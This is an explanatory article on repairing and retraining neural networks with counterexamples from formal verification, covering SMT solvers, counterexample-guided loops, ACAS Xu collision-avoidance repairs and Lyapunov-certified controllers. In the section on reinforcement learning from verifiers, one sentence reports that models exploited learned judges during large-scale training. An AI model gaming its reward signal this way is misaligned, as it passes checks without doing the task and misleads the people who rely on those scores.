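# Training AI models on counterexamples from formal verification

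## What a counterexample is and how it can enter training

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish whether a system, such as a circuit, a program or a neural network, meets its specification. A specification states precisely what the system must do or must never do, in a form that a tool can check. When the system violates its specification, many tools return a counterexample, which is a concrete input, state or run on which the violation happens. An engineer can replay the counterexample to find the fault and fix it.

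Engineers have debugged hardware and software this way since the 1980s. In machine learning, developers can also train a system further on the cases it gets wrong. They hope the system will then obey the specification in general, but the training may only patch it, correcting the counterexamples used while leaving other violations of the same specification. Researchers have tried the idea on aircraft-control networks, agents that learn by trial and error, and language models that write plans, code and proofs. Whether they get a general repair or a patch depends on the tool, the model and how the counterexample enters training.

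### The tools and what they return

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) precisely defines counterexamples for systems that map numbers to numbers. A property is a pair of sets: the inputs to which a rule applies, and the outputs that the rule allows. A specification is a collection of properties, and a counterexample is an input from the first set whose output falls outside the second. The paper also defines a satisfaction function, which turns each output into a number that is negative exactly when the output breaks the rule. To check a property, one searches the input set for the input whose output gives the lowest number. If that number is negative, the input is the most-violating counterexample; otherwise, the property holds for every input in the set.

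A model checker explores the states in a model of a system that changes over time and tests a temporal rule, for instance that two processes never enter the same protected stretch of code at once. *Turing Lecture* describes the method, which Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis founded in 1981, as an exhaustive search through a finite graph of states. If the rule fails, the search ends with a counterexample, a run that shows the failure. Clarke writes there that some people use model checking for the counterexamples alone. The method's weakness is the number of states it may have to search. A system of n processes with m states each can have m to the power n states overall, so ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion.

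An SMT solver is a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data, or shows that none exist. To check a rule, the user gives the solver the rule's negation. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard language for such solvers, allows three answers. "Sat" means that the solver found satisfying values, which are the counterexample. "Unsat" means that none exist, so the rule holds. "Unknown" means that the search was inconclusive, either because the solver hit a time or memory limit or because, as cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains, its procedure is incomplete for that kind of problem. A solver may print values after "unknown" as well, but the standard requires them to satisfy the formula only after "sat". Anyone collecting training data from these outputs may therefore pick up values that are not counterexamples.

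Program verifiers often rely on an SMT solver. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, splits a program and its proof into proof obligations, the separate logical claims it must establish before it accepts the program. When an obligation fails, Verus does not always return a counterexample. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) point out in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* that its messages often name only the failed obligation and leave out the program state responsible. An obligation can also fail because of a mistake in the proof, even when the program is correct. In their running example, the binary search is correct, but an index range in the proof is one position too wide.

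Property-based testing takes less effort and gives weaker guarantees. A tool automatically generates many inputs, runs the program on each, and returns one that breaks a stated property, such as that a sorting function returns its items in order. Simulation-based tools work in much the same way with whole scenes. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, tested a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a disabled vehicle. Their tool varied the positions, the car's speed and the color of the disabled vehicle, and found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The tool returned a trace of the simulation, ending in a crash.

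### What "no counterexample found" means

Boetius and colleagues call a search tool sound if it reports only real violations, and complete if it always finds a counterexample when one exists. A verifier is both, so when it finds no counterexample, that proves none exists. Falsifiers, such as property-based tests and simulation searches, are sound but incomplete, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

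A search that finds no counterexamples proves little. Dreossi and colleagues trained a neural network for 100,000 episodes to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied the cart's starting position and angle and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed on 38 of 1,000 samples. If all 1,000 had passed, and the samples were independent and random, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate under that sampling was below about 0.3%. A controller that runs many thousands of times could still have many failures at that rate.

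A proof covers only the system model and the range of inputs that the user gave the verifier. Merz (2008) notes that limits on time and memory often mean that only an approximate model can be checked, and that a pass then no longer guarantees that the system is correct. A proof about a network's inputs between 0 and 1 likewise does not extend to an input of 1.1. Some verifiers give a certified bound instead of a plain pass. This bound is a provable limit on how badly a model can violate a specification anywhere in a region of inputs.

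### The counterexample-guided loop

Vick, Kang and Tripakis observe in *Counterexample Classification* (2021) that a single specification can have too many counterexamples to list, most of which repeat the same few kinds of misbehavior. Developers therefore tend to work in a loop, finding counterexamples, changing the model to remove them, and checking again.

The pattern comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, where it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening, 2020) describes the loop. A synthesizer proposes a program that meets the specification on a short list of inputs. A solver then looks for any possible input on which the program fails. If there is none, the program is correct and the loop stops. Otherwise the failing input joins the list and the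 synthesizer tries again.

Boetius and colleagues write the same loop for neural networks as an optimization problem. After N counterexamples x₁, …, x_N, the repair step chooses new weights θ to

minimize J(θ), subject to s(f_θ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where f_θ is the network, s is the satisfaction function and J measures what the repair costs in ordinary performance, for example the usual training error or the distance from the original weights. A verifier then searches for the input that minimizes s(f_θ(x)) over the whole input set. The true problem has infinitely many constraints, one for every input, and the loop stands in for them with a finite and growing list. Everything depends on whether satisfying the listed constraints tends to satisfy the unlisted ones.

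### Routes into training

The oldest method is to add the counterexample to the training data with a correct label. Dreossi and colleagues did this for a network that detects cars in road images, using images they had rendered themselves. In one image, the network detected only one of two cars. Whoever renders a scene already knows how many cars are in it, so the correct label is available without extra work. Labeling can be harder in other settings, because a specification can rule out an answer without determining which answer is right. Polgreen and colleagues had this problem because their specifications did not always determine a single correct output for a given input.

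Training on a counterexample doesn't require a label if the trainer adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty is zero when the output satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The satisfaction function supplies this term directly. A stricter variant makes satisfying the rule on the collected counterexamples a hard constraint, as in the formula above. Both methods need a measure of how wrong an output is that changes smoothly with the weights, which a compiler's error message does not provide.

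In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. A counterexample can serve as a starting scenario. For instance, each of the 38 failing cart-pole configurations could start a new practice episode, although Dreossi and colleagues used them only for testing. The agent would still have to discover what to do from that starting point.

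A checker can also score a model's own attempts, with a reward only for those that pass. Alternatively, the trainer can pair a passing attempt with a failing one and train the model to prefer the passing one, often using direct preference optimization (DPO). Both methods suit language models, whose outputs are long and whose errors have no smooth measure. However, they waste information, because the checker may produce a detailed failing run but training uses only the pass-or-fail verdict.

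The remaining route treats the counterexample as text, which preserves its detail. During training, a language model can read the counterexample as part of the problem or learn to write it. Sun and colleagues train a model to write out a failing program state before it repairs a proof. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the model's answer is a counterexample to a false mathematical statement, and a short piece of Python code checks it within tens of milliseconds.

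For language models, most of these routes use one of two training procedures. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example outputs, adjusting its weights to make those outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from a verifier, the model produces its own attempts, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The usual algorithm for the latter is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of outputs. The algorithm takes each output's reward r, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

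A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Outputs with positive A become more probable, and those with negative A become less probable. The algorithm limits this change by capping the effect of any one update and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needed a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward, but here the group mean replaces that network. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 outputs per question to train their R1-Zero model. They took rewards from fixed rules, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or running test cases with a compiler. They did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such judges in large-scale training.

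If 4 of 16 attempts pass a strict checker, GRPO computes a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of A ≈ 1.73 and each failing one gets A ≈ −0.58. If no attempt passes, every reward equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A pass/fail reward is therefore least useful on the problems where the model most needs help. One way around this is to give partial credit, for example for each proof obligation that an attempt meets.

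### Counterexamples at run time

Showing a counterexample to a finished model does not train it, because the weights stay the same. Polgreen and colleagues trained a network once, on about 29 million randomly generated programs, and then placed it in a CEGIS loop where each counterexample led to new example inputs for the network. The loop nearly doubled the number of benchmark problems that the network solved. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model counterexamples while it repairs Verus proofs. With ten counterexamples and a single attempt, the system repaired 106 of 187 broken proofs, only six more than with one counterexample.

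Run-time gains are real and often require few resources, but they complicate the evidence on training. If a retrained model also gets a checker's feedback during the test, a better score may come from the new weights or from the feedback. Separating the two effects requires testing the model before and after training, with either the same feedback both times or none at all.

### A line and a table

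A small example shows why the same correction can generalize in one model and not in another. Suppose the specification requires f(x) to be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and the model is the line f(x) = 2x − 0.5. The model violates the specification at every x in that range below 0.25, and the worst violation is at x = 0, where f(x) = −0.5.

Suppose the verifier returns x = 0, and training repairs it by raising the constant term by just enough. The model becomes f(x) = 2x, which obeys the rule on the whole range, so repairing one counterexample has removed infinitely many. Now suppose the verifier returns x = 0.2. There f is only −0.1, so training raises the constant term by 0.1 and the model becomes f(x) = 2x − 0.4. The violations between 0.2 and 0.25 are gone, but every x below 0.2 still breaks the rule. Later rounds might return 0.1 and then 0.05. Boetius and colleagues proved that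 even for a model this simple, the loop can run forever if the counterexamples come in an unlucky order.

A table could replace the line, storing an independent value at each of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. If these values match the original line's, the 25 entries from 0 to 0.24 violate the rule. Correcting any one of them, even the worst, leaves the other 24 unchanged, so the table needs 25 corrections whichever violation the verifier returns each time.

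Generalization therefore depends on the class of model and on which counterexample the tool returns. The line generalizes because all its outputs share one intercept. For the same reason, raising the intercept by 0.5 also raises every output above x = 0.25, where the line already satisfied the rule, while the table's 25 corrections leave its 76 correct entries unchanged. Tilting the line to f(x) = 1.5x also satisfies the rule and changes the correct outputs less. A neural network falls somewhere between the line and the table. Its inputs share weights, but it has enough weights to bend its output around a single point. Nobody can tell in advance whether a given repair will behave more like the line's or the table's, so its effect has to be measured.

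### How far a repair reaches

The weakest measurement is to test the retrained model on the same counterexamples it trained on. Success shows only that training took effect, since the table and the line both pass this test.

Held-out counterexamples are more informative. These are violations of the same specification that the developers found before training but did not train on. After a single correction, the table fails on them and the line, repaired at x = 0, passes. However, the result depends on how the counterexamples are split. When many are near-copies of each other, as Vick and colleagues describe, a random split puts copies on both sides and makes the model look better than it is. Holding out an entire kind of violation is a harder and fairer test.

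Held-out cases test only for the old model's mistakes, so even a perfect score on them can miss new ones created by retraining. For example, training might turn the line into f(x) = 0.1 − 0.2x. The model would then obey the rule for every x below 0.25, the entire region where the old model broke it, but would break it for every x above 0.5. Finding these new violations requires another search, run on the retrained model. If a verifier finds none, the repair is complete within the stated range, whereas a falsifier that finds none provides evidence only as strong as its search was thorough.

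Testing on new tasks or specifications shows whether the model has gained a skill that applies beyond the rule it trained on. Training against a checker can produce such transfer. The reinforcement learning stage in *DeepSeekMath* used only questions related to two English-language benchmarks, yet the model's scores on two Chinese benchmarks rose from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. That training scored answers and used no counterexamples, so the result makes similar transfer from counterexamples plausible but doesn't establish it.

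The last measurement is how much a repair harms ordinary performance. This includes drawdown, the share of previously correct behavior that the repair breaks. Suppose that the original line was right wherever it obeyed the rule, and that errors of up to 0.1 are tolerable. Raising the intercept by 0.5 then has a drawdown of 100%. Tilting the line to 1.5x keeps only the correct outputs from x = 0.8 upward within tolerance, for a drawdown of about 73%, and the table's drawdown is zero. Measuring ordinary performance also exposes vacuous satisfaction, which means meeting an "if A then B" rule only because A never happens. A car that never overtakes will pass any search for unsafe overtaking, so its fault shows up only when someone measures its travel time.

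## Repairing an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Several early studies of counterexample-guided repair used the same test case, a set of 45 small neural networks that produce turning advice for an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes near. The networks belong to ACAS Xu, the unmanned version of a collision-avoidance system called ACAS X. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The networks approximate that table in less than 3 megabytes, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*.

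Replacing the table with a network saves memory but makes the system harder to check, because a table has a finite number of entries while a network accepts infinitely many inputs. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests cannot rule out a dangerous answer between the simulated points.

### The networks and their rules

Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ from the aircraft's own heading to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two aircraft's speeds. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine settings). For example, N(2,9) applies when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large.

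Each network outputs five scores, y₁ to y₅, for the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The lowest score determines the advisory. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks. Property 8 concerns N(2,9) and an intruder that is behind the aircraft, off to one side, and flying in nearly the same direction. In that situation the network should either report that the aircraft is clear of conflict or keep advising a weak left turn. As a formula, with distance in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians:

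if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −3π/4, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds lie between 600 and 1,200,

then min(y₁, y₂) < min(y₃, y₄, y₅).

Katz and colleagues checked the properties with an SMT solver they had built for ReLU networks. After about 11 hours, the solver found a counterexample to property 8. The network's advice on that input also disagreed with the lookup table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so this was a real fault.

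Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but Katz and colleagues report that these were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly chosen rule as well as a bad network, and training on it would then change the network when the rule needs fixing.

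### Retraining with a growing penalty

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, automated the whole loop of finding violations, retraining and checking. Their tool first turns a property into a satisfaction function. It writes the property as a list of requirements that must all hold, each of which may offer alternatives. It then takes the best value among the alternatives and the worst value among the requirements. For property 8, ignoring ties, this works out to

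s(y) = min(y₃, y₄, y₅) − min(y₁, y₂).

Suppose the scores are 20 for clear of conflict, 15 for weak left, 30 for weak right, 12 for strong left and 25 for strong right. The best permitted advisory scores 15 and the best forbidden one scores 12, so s = −3. The network would advise a strong left turn, which violates the rule.

Next, a global optimizer searches the property's input region for the point where s is lowest. It only runs the network and doesn't analyze the weights, so the search is fast but can miss violations. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared three optimizers and chose the one that found the worst violations. They found that training on the worst violation led to more successful repairs than stopping each search at the first negative value.

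The tool then resumes ordinary training with an additional term in the loss. For counterexamples x₁, …, x_N, it minimizes

L(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −s(f_θ(xᵢ))),

where θ now stands for the network's weights, L is the original training loss and each μᵢ is a penalty weight that starts at 1. A counterexample with s = −3, for instance, adds 3 to the loss. If a counterexample survives a round of training, the tool doubles its penalty weight and trains again. The original loss restrains the repair, because weights that fix the counterexamples by ruining everything else would score badly on it. As the ACAS Xu training data are not public, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used randomly chosen inputs and the original network's own outputs instead.

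Once the network handles all the collected counterexamples, the optimizer searches for more. If it finds no more, the tool calls ERAN, a verifier that can prove the property for the entire region. If ERAN finds a counterexample, the tool resumes training. The tool usually calls ERAN only once, which saves time because proofs take much longer than searches.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried this on 36 repair tasks, each with a three-hour limit. The tool produced a provably correct network in 28 cases, ran out of time in six, and ended without a verdict from ERAN in two. The repaired networks gave the same advice as the originals on a median of 99.5% of random inputs. One network gave the same advice on only 14.5%, although its scores had barely changed. Near-ties between scores or a mistake in the table may explain this. A rival tool, nRepair, repaired 29 cases but kept only 87.6% of the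 original advice. It sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network and preserves the winning advisory but not the scores.

For the 28 successes, ERAN proved that no violation remains in the region, so held-out counterexamples are not needed to check whether the repair generalized. However, all 28 concerned property 2, whose violations had already been deemed acceptable, and the tool ran out of time on property 8. The experiment is good evidence that penalized retraining can enforce a rule across a region with little downside, but weak evidence that it made these networks safer.

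Repairs lowered accuracy more, and sometimes failed, when the tool had to fix more at once. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues required that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. Repairing the network for one image at a time worked for all 100 images and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. Repairing it for ten images at a time also always worked but brought the median down to 93.1%, and with 25 at a time one of four attempts failed. The proofs here cover only small changes to the images used in each repair and guarantee nothing about other images.

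### Calculating the smallest repair

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) replaced retraining with an exact calculation. This is difficult because changing a weight in a ReLU network alters the signals that pass through the active units and can also switch units on or off. Each switch changes the formula that connects the weights to the output, and there are too many possible combinations of active and inactive units for an exact repair to be feasible in practice.

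The repair method keeps two copies of the network. The first copy retains its original weights and determines only which units are on. The second uses those on-off settings to compute the output, and the repair changes only the second copy's weights. Because the settings no longer depend on the changed weights, the output is a linear function of any change to a single layer. Finding the smallest change that satisfies the rule is then a linear program, a standard kind of problem that solvers handle efficiently even with many variables.

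In a small example by Sotoudeh and Thakur, a network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The rule requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are changes to three weights in the first layer, the repaired outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The first output is low enough only if Δ₂ is at least 0.6. Setting Δ₂ to 0.6 also lowers the second output to −1.9, and setting Δ₃ to about 1.13 then raises it to −0.2. No repair with a smaller sum of absolute changes works. If no repair of the chosen layer exists, the solver proves it, whereas a failed training run doesn't show whether different settings would have succeeded.

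The method also extends from single points to regions. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces, and its output is linear on each piece. The on-off settings stay fixed during the repair, so these pieces do not move. If a linear function satisfies a linear rule at every corner of a piece, it satisfies the rule everywhere in that piece, so repairing the corners is enough to repair the infinitely many points between them.

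Sotoudeh and Thakur had to simplify property 8 to apply the method to N(2,9). The property covers a five-dimensional region, but existing techniques could compute the pieces of a network this size only on two-dimensional slices, so they picked ten random slices that contained violations. A linear program also cannot express a choice between two permitted advisories, so at each corner they required whichever of the two the original network had favored. Any network that meets this stricter requirement also satisfies property 8 on the slices.

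The repair took 21 seconds and provably corrected all ten slices, which had more than 150,000 corners between them. It changed only the last layer. For every other layer, the solver showed that no repair existed.

### The held-out test

To test whether the repair generalized, Sotoudeh and Thakur collected 5,466 further counterexamples to property 8 from 12 other random slices. The repaired network handled 5,176 of them (94.7%) correctly. They also sampled 5,466 points that the original network had handled correctly, and the repaired network also got all of them right.

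They compared this with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same number of points, randomly sampled from the ten slices. The first adjusted all the weights and was meant to run until every sampled point was correct. The second adjusted only one layer, penalized large changes, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the points.

| Version of N(2,9) | Errors on sampled repair points | Errors on 5,466 held-out counterexamples | Errors on 5,466 previously correct points |
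|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5,466 | 0 |
| Provable Repair | 0 | 290 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 181 | 216 | 650 |
| Fine-tuning, one of the last two layers | 10 to 50 | 0 | under 1% |
| Fine-tuning, one earlier layer | 10 to 50 | over 90% | under 1% |

Fine-tuning all layers fixed slightly more held-out counterexamples than Provable Repair did, but it introduced errors on 12% of the points the network had previously handled correctly. It also never reached its goal. After 1,000 passes through the data, which took 78 minutes, the fine-tuned network made more errors on the sampled repair points than the original network had.

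Fine-tuning one of the last two layers is a stronger alternative. It fixed every held-out counterexample and broke fewer than 1% of the previously correct points. Sotoudeh and Thakur reject it as a repair because it made new errors on the points it was supposed to fix. Their objection is fair if the user needs a guarantee, but fine-tuning did better than their method on the held-out counterexamples.

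However, Property 8 permits "clear of conflict" everywhere in its region, so a network that gave this advice for every input would fix all 5,466 counterexamples and be useless for avoiding collisions. The last column of the table is therefore a necessary check, but a limited one. Sotoudeh and Thakur sampled the previously correct points in much the same way as the counterexamples, so the absence of errors is probably weak evidence about encounters outside the property's region, such as one with an intruder directly ahead.

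The held-out counterexamples also resemble the repaired ones, because they break the same rule in the same network and lie within the same five-dimensional region. Two random planes in five dimensions usually do not meet, so few of the held-out points can be copies of repaired ones. But counterexamples within one slice can lie close together and have much the same cause. With only 12 slices, the test is closer to 12 independent trials than to 5,466. The 290 failures could be spread across all the slices or concentrated in one. If they were concentrated, that would suggest the repair missed an entire kind of violation.

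The choice of layer probably helped the repair generalize. The last layer has only 255 adjustable numbers, which all inputs share, so changing it is like shifting the straight line in the earlier example. Fine-tuning fixed fewer than 10% of the held-out counterexamples when applied to any single layer before the last two.

Fine-tuning did better on another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests. Their network recognized 96.5% of clean handwritten digits but only 19.5% of digits obscured by fog. They used the exact method to repair it on 100 lines, each running from a clean image to its foggy version. Repairing the second layer raised accuracy on other foggy images by 42.9 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 2.4. Fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate gained 60.0 points and lost 3.2, which many users would prefer. With a different learning rate it gained 37.7 points and lost 31.4,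 a risk the exact method avoids because it has no learning rate to choose.

### Whether the loop ends

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the slices in a single round. One could add the 290 remaining violations to the list, repair again, and then search for any violations that remain, but nothing so far guarantees that this process would finish.

Boetius and colleagues treated repair as robust optimization, which means finding the best choice that satisfies a constraint under every condition in some set. An engineer might use it to find the cheapest bridge that stands under every load in a given range. In network repair, the choice is the network's weights, and the conditions are all the inputs that a property covers. The repair loop replaces this full set of inputs with a short list of counterexamples.

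If the loop ends, its result is also optimal. The final weights have the lowest objective value of any weights that satisfy the short list of conditions. The full list only adds restrictions, so no weights that satisfy it can have a lower value, and the verifier has confirmed that the final weights satisfy it. If a repair step finds only a local optimum, as neural network training generally does, the result is guaranteed to be only locally optimal.

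Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always ends for some simple models. These include models whose satisfaction function is linear in the input, such as linear regression with a linear rule. If the input region has flat sides and a finite number of corners, the worst violation always occurs at a corner. A repaired corner cannot become a counterexample again, because every later repair must also satisfy the rule there. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, so at most 32 counterexamples can arise.

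The same argument works for a single ReLU unit and for linear classifiers. Their outputs only rise or only fall as any one input increases, so a worst violation again occurs at a corner of the box. If several inputs tie for worst, the verifier has to return one at a corner. In a full network, the worst violation can lie anywhere in the box and can move after each repair.

Boetius and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loop never ends. The simplest has one weight θ and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x). The goal is to minimize the first output while keeping the sum of the two at or above 1 for every real number x. Setting θ to −1 solves the problem, with a first output of 1. But the first output is 0 for any positive θ, so the loop tries those values first. If it starts at θ = 1, the outputs add up to 0 at x = 1, which is a counterexample. Raising θ to 2 fixes this and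 keeps the first output at 0, but now x = 2 is a counterexample, and θ rises to 3. The loop can continue forever, moving further from the solution at each step.

This construction needs an input that can grow without limit, but aircraft speeds and distances are bounded. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the loop ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, nor find a case in which it does not.

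They did show that bounded inputs do not rule out the unlucky orders of counterexamples mentioned earlier if the verifier may return any violation. Suppose the model f(x) = θ − x must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and repair minimizes the absolute value of θ. The correct answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, the most-violating counterexample is x = 1, and repairing it gives the correct answer in one round. But a verifier that stops at the first violation might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Each repair sets θ to the latest counterexample, so after any number of rounds, the model still violates the requirement on more than half of the range.

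Jha and Seshia examined the choice of counterexample for program synthesis in *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014). They studied minimal counterexamples, which come first in some chosen ordering. Boetius and colleagues point out that most-violating counterexamples are a special case, ordered by the size of the violation. Their termination question is harder than the usual one in program synthesis, because the termination proofs they cite from that field assume a finite set of possible inputs, so that the loop eventually runs out of counterexamples.

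### Fast searches and slow proofs

Boetius and colleagues found that verifiers that find the worst violation lose most of their theoretical advantage in practice. They modified ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue to the worst one, and repaired networks with each version. Their test cases included 34 repairs of ACAS Xu networks and 50 of a digit-recognition network. On both, training on the worst counterexamples usually required fewer rounds, but each round took longer, and stopping early was faster overall in most cases. The endless sequences of rounds that are possible in theory did not prevent these repairs.

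Falsifiers saved more time. On the digit network, Boetius and colleagues started with a simple falsifier that adjusts an input step by step to worsen the violation, and used the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more. The falsifier was about ten times as fast as the early-stopping verifier and sometimes found larger violations. The verifier often found a few counterexamples that the falsifier had missed, which led to further rounds of repair. A falsifier can thus find most of the counterexamples, but relying on it alone would often have left violations in place.

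For linear models, the corner argument led to a better repair method. Boetius and colleagues repaired small regression models that predict where a database stores a record. Each model has one input, so a rule that holds at both ends of the input's range holds throughout. They could therefore give a solver the complete problem, with two conditions per rule, and skip the loop. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models satisfied their rules afterwards, compared with 58% for SpecRepair. The solver finds a repair whenever one exists, so SpecRepair's penalty method must have missed some possible repairs. Nobody can measure this shortfall for a large network, because no method can determine which failed repairs were possible.

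### Larger networks and newer methods

N(2,9) has about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Newer studies use larger networks, but most correct misclassifications rather than violations that a verifier found. Those studies can show whether a correction also fixes similar errors, but not whether the network satisfies a formal rule.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods under the same conditions. Retraining the whole model corrected more errors than changing selected layers or neurons. All the methods became less effective as models grew more complex. None achieved the best repair while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and backward compatibility, which is essentially drawdown.

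The comparison did not include SpecRepair or Provable Repair. You et al. identified 36 methods but dropped 19 that they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt. They also note that some earlier studies used part of their test data for the repair, which makes a repair appear to generalize better than it does. Older success rates are therefore somewhat suspect unless the researchers kept the repair and test data separate, as they did in the N(2,9) test.

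Exact repair has also been applied to Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired two text-classifying Transformers that could be fooled by small changes in wording that preserved the meaning. The method changes the layer just before the final one, which has far more adjustable weights than the final one. In an ordinary network, the output is not a linear function of those weights, so the method uses a linear approximation to solve for a small change, updates the approximation and repeats. Each solution must correct the chosen texts while keeping the answers on a second, protected set.

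Hsu and colleagues report that the method corrected every chosen text and preserved every protected answer. On unseen attacks, it did up to 18.8 percentage points better than methods based on gradient training. Fine-tuning a full layer also corrected every text in the repair set but generalized worst of all the methods they compared. They attribute this to overfitting, which is worse when there are few examples to repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw the same tendency in their fog experiment, where fine-tuning was weakest with only ten lines. On N(2,9), however, fine-tuning all layers fixed slightly more held-out cases than the exact repair.

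The method also guarantees that each repaired answer stays the same under small changes to the network's internal representation of the text. Changing one word may shift that representation by more than the guarantee allows, so the proof is much narrower than ERAN's, which covered an entire region of flight conditions.

Some evidence suggests that repairs carry over between different kinds of error. In *DeepProv* (2025), repairs to image classifiers worked best against the attack they targeted but also partly protected against others. Holding out a whole type of attack is a harder test than holding out more points from the same region, and it seems realistic to expect partial success.

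In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) worked with a different type of model, a controller that divides the possible situations into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each. When a verifier cannot prove a controller safe, their method changes the actions in selected cells and leaves the others unchanged. They proved that this procedure always ends, a guarantee they say is lost when repairing by fine-tuning, but it can end without finding a safe controller. Each faulty cell also needs its own correction, like the table entries in the earlier example.

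## A flight controller trained against violations of a stability condition

Each ACAS Xu property applies to a single piece of advice. A controller that keeps a drone hovering sets the thrust perhaps a hundred times a second. The drone should settle into a hover and stay there, which is a rule about the whole flight. Checking this rule directly would mean following every possible flight for an unlimited time. Control engineers instead use a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, which turns the rule about whole flights into a condition on single steps.

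### A quantity that must fall at every step

A state is a list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as a drone's position, tilt and speeds. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state an energy-like number that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling by enough, the system must approach the target, much as a marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. Researchers usually cannot calculate the whole region, so they try to prove stability for as much of it as possible.

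Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, define this part with a box B of states and a threshold ρ. The certified region S contains every state in B where V(x) < ρ. If x′ is the state that follows x under the controller, then every x in S must satisfy

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ ∈ B,

where κ is a positive constant that sets how fast V must fall. With κ = 0.1, V has to drop by at least 10% per step. A system that starts in S can then never leave it, so checking one step from every state in S covers flights of any length.

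A counterexample is a state in S where V falls too little on the next step or the next state lies outside B. Yang and colleagues give a simple system in which a point moves in a plane. Its next state is x + 0.1u, the controller's action is u = −x, and V is the sum of the squared coordinates. Each step shrinks V by 19%, so the condition holds for κ = 0.1. Suppose a trained controller wrongly pushes outward at (0.5, 0), with u = (0.5, 0). The next state is (0.55, 0), and V rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. The condition allows at most 0.225, so (0.5, 0) is a counterexample with a violation of 0.0775.

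Such a counterexample can arise because the controller is bad or because V has the wrong shape. Yang and colleagues train the two together, so training may remove the violation by changing either one. In the ACAS Xu repairs, the rule was fixed and only the network could change.

### Exact counterexamples and their neighbors

Early studies called an exact solver during training and added each counterexample it returned to the training data. Some used SMT solvers. Others used mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1 for whether a ReLU unit is off or on. Yang and colleagues describe the drawbacks of both. SMT solvers perform poorly once the controller, the physics and V are combined in one formula, so they had been used only with simple controllers. Mixed-integer solvers can handle more dimensions, but they require the system's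 dynamics, the equations that determine its next state, to be approximated by linear pieces. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier methods using such solvers handled at most four state variables.

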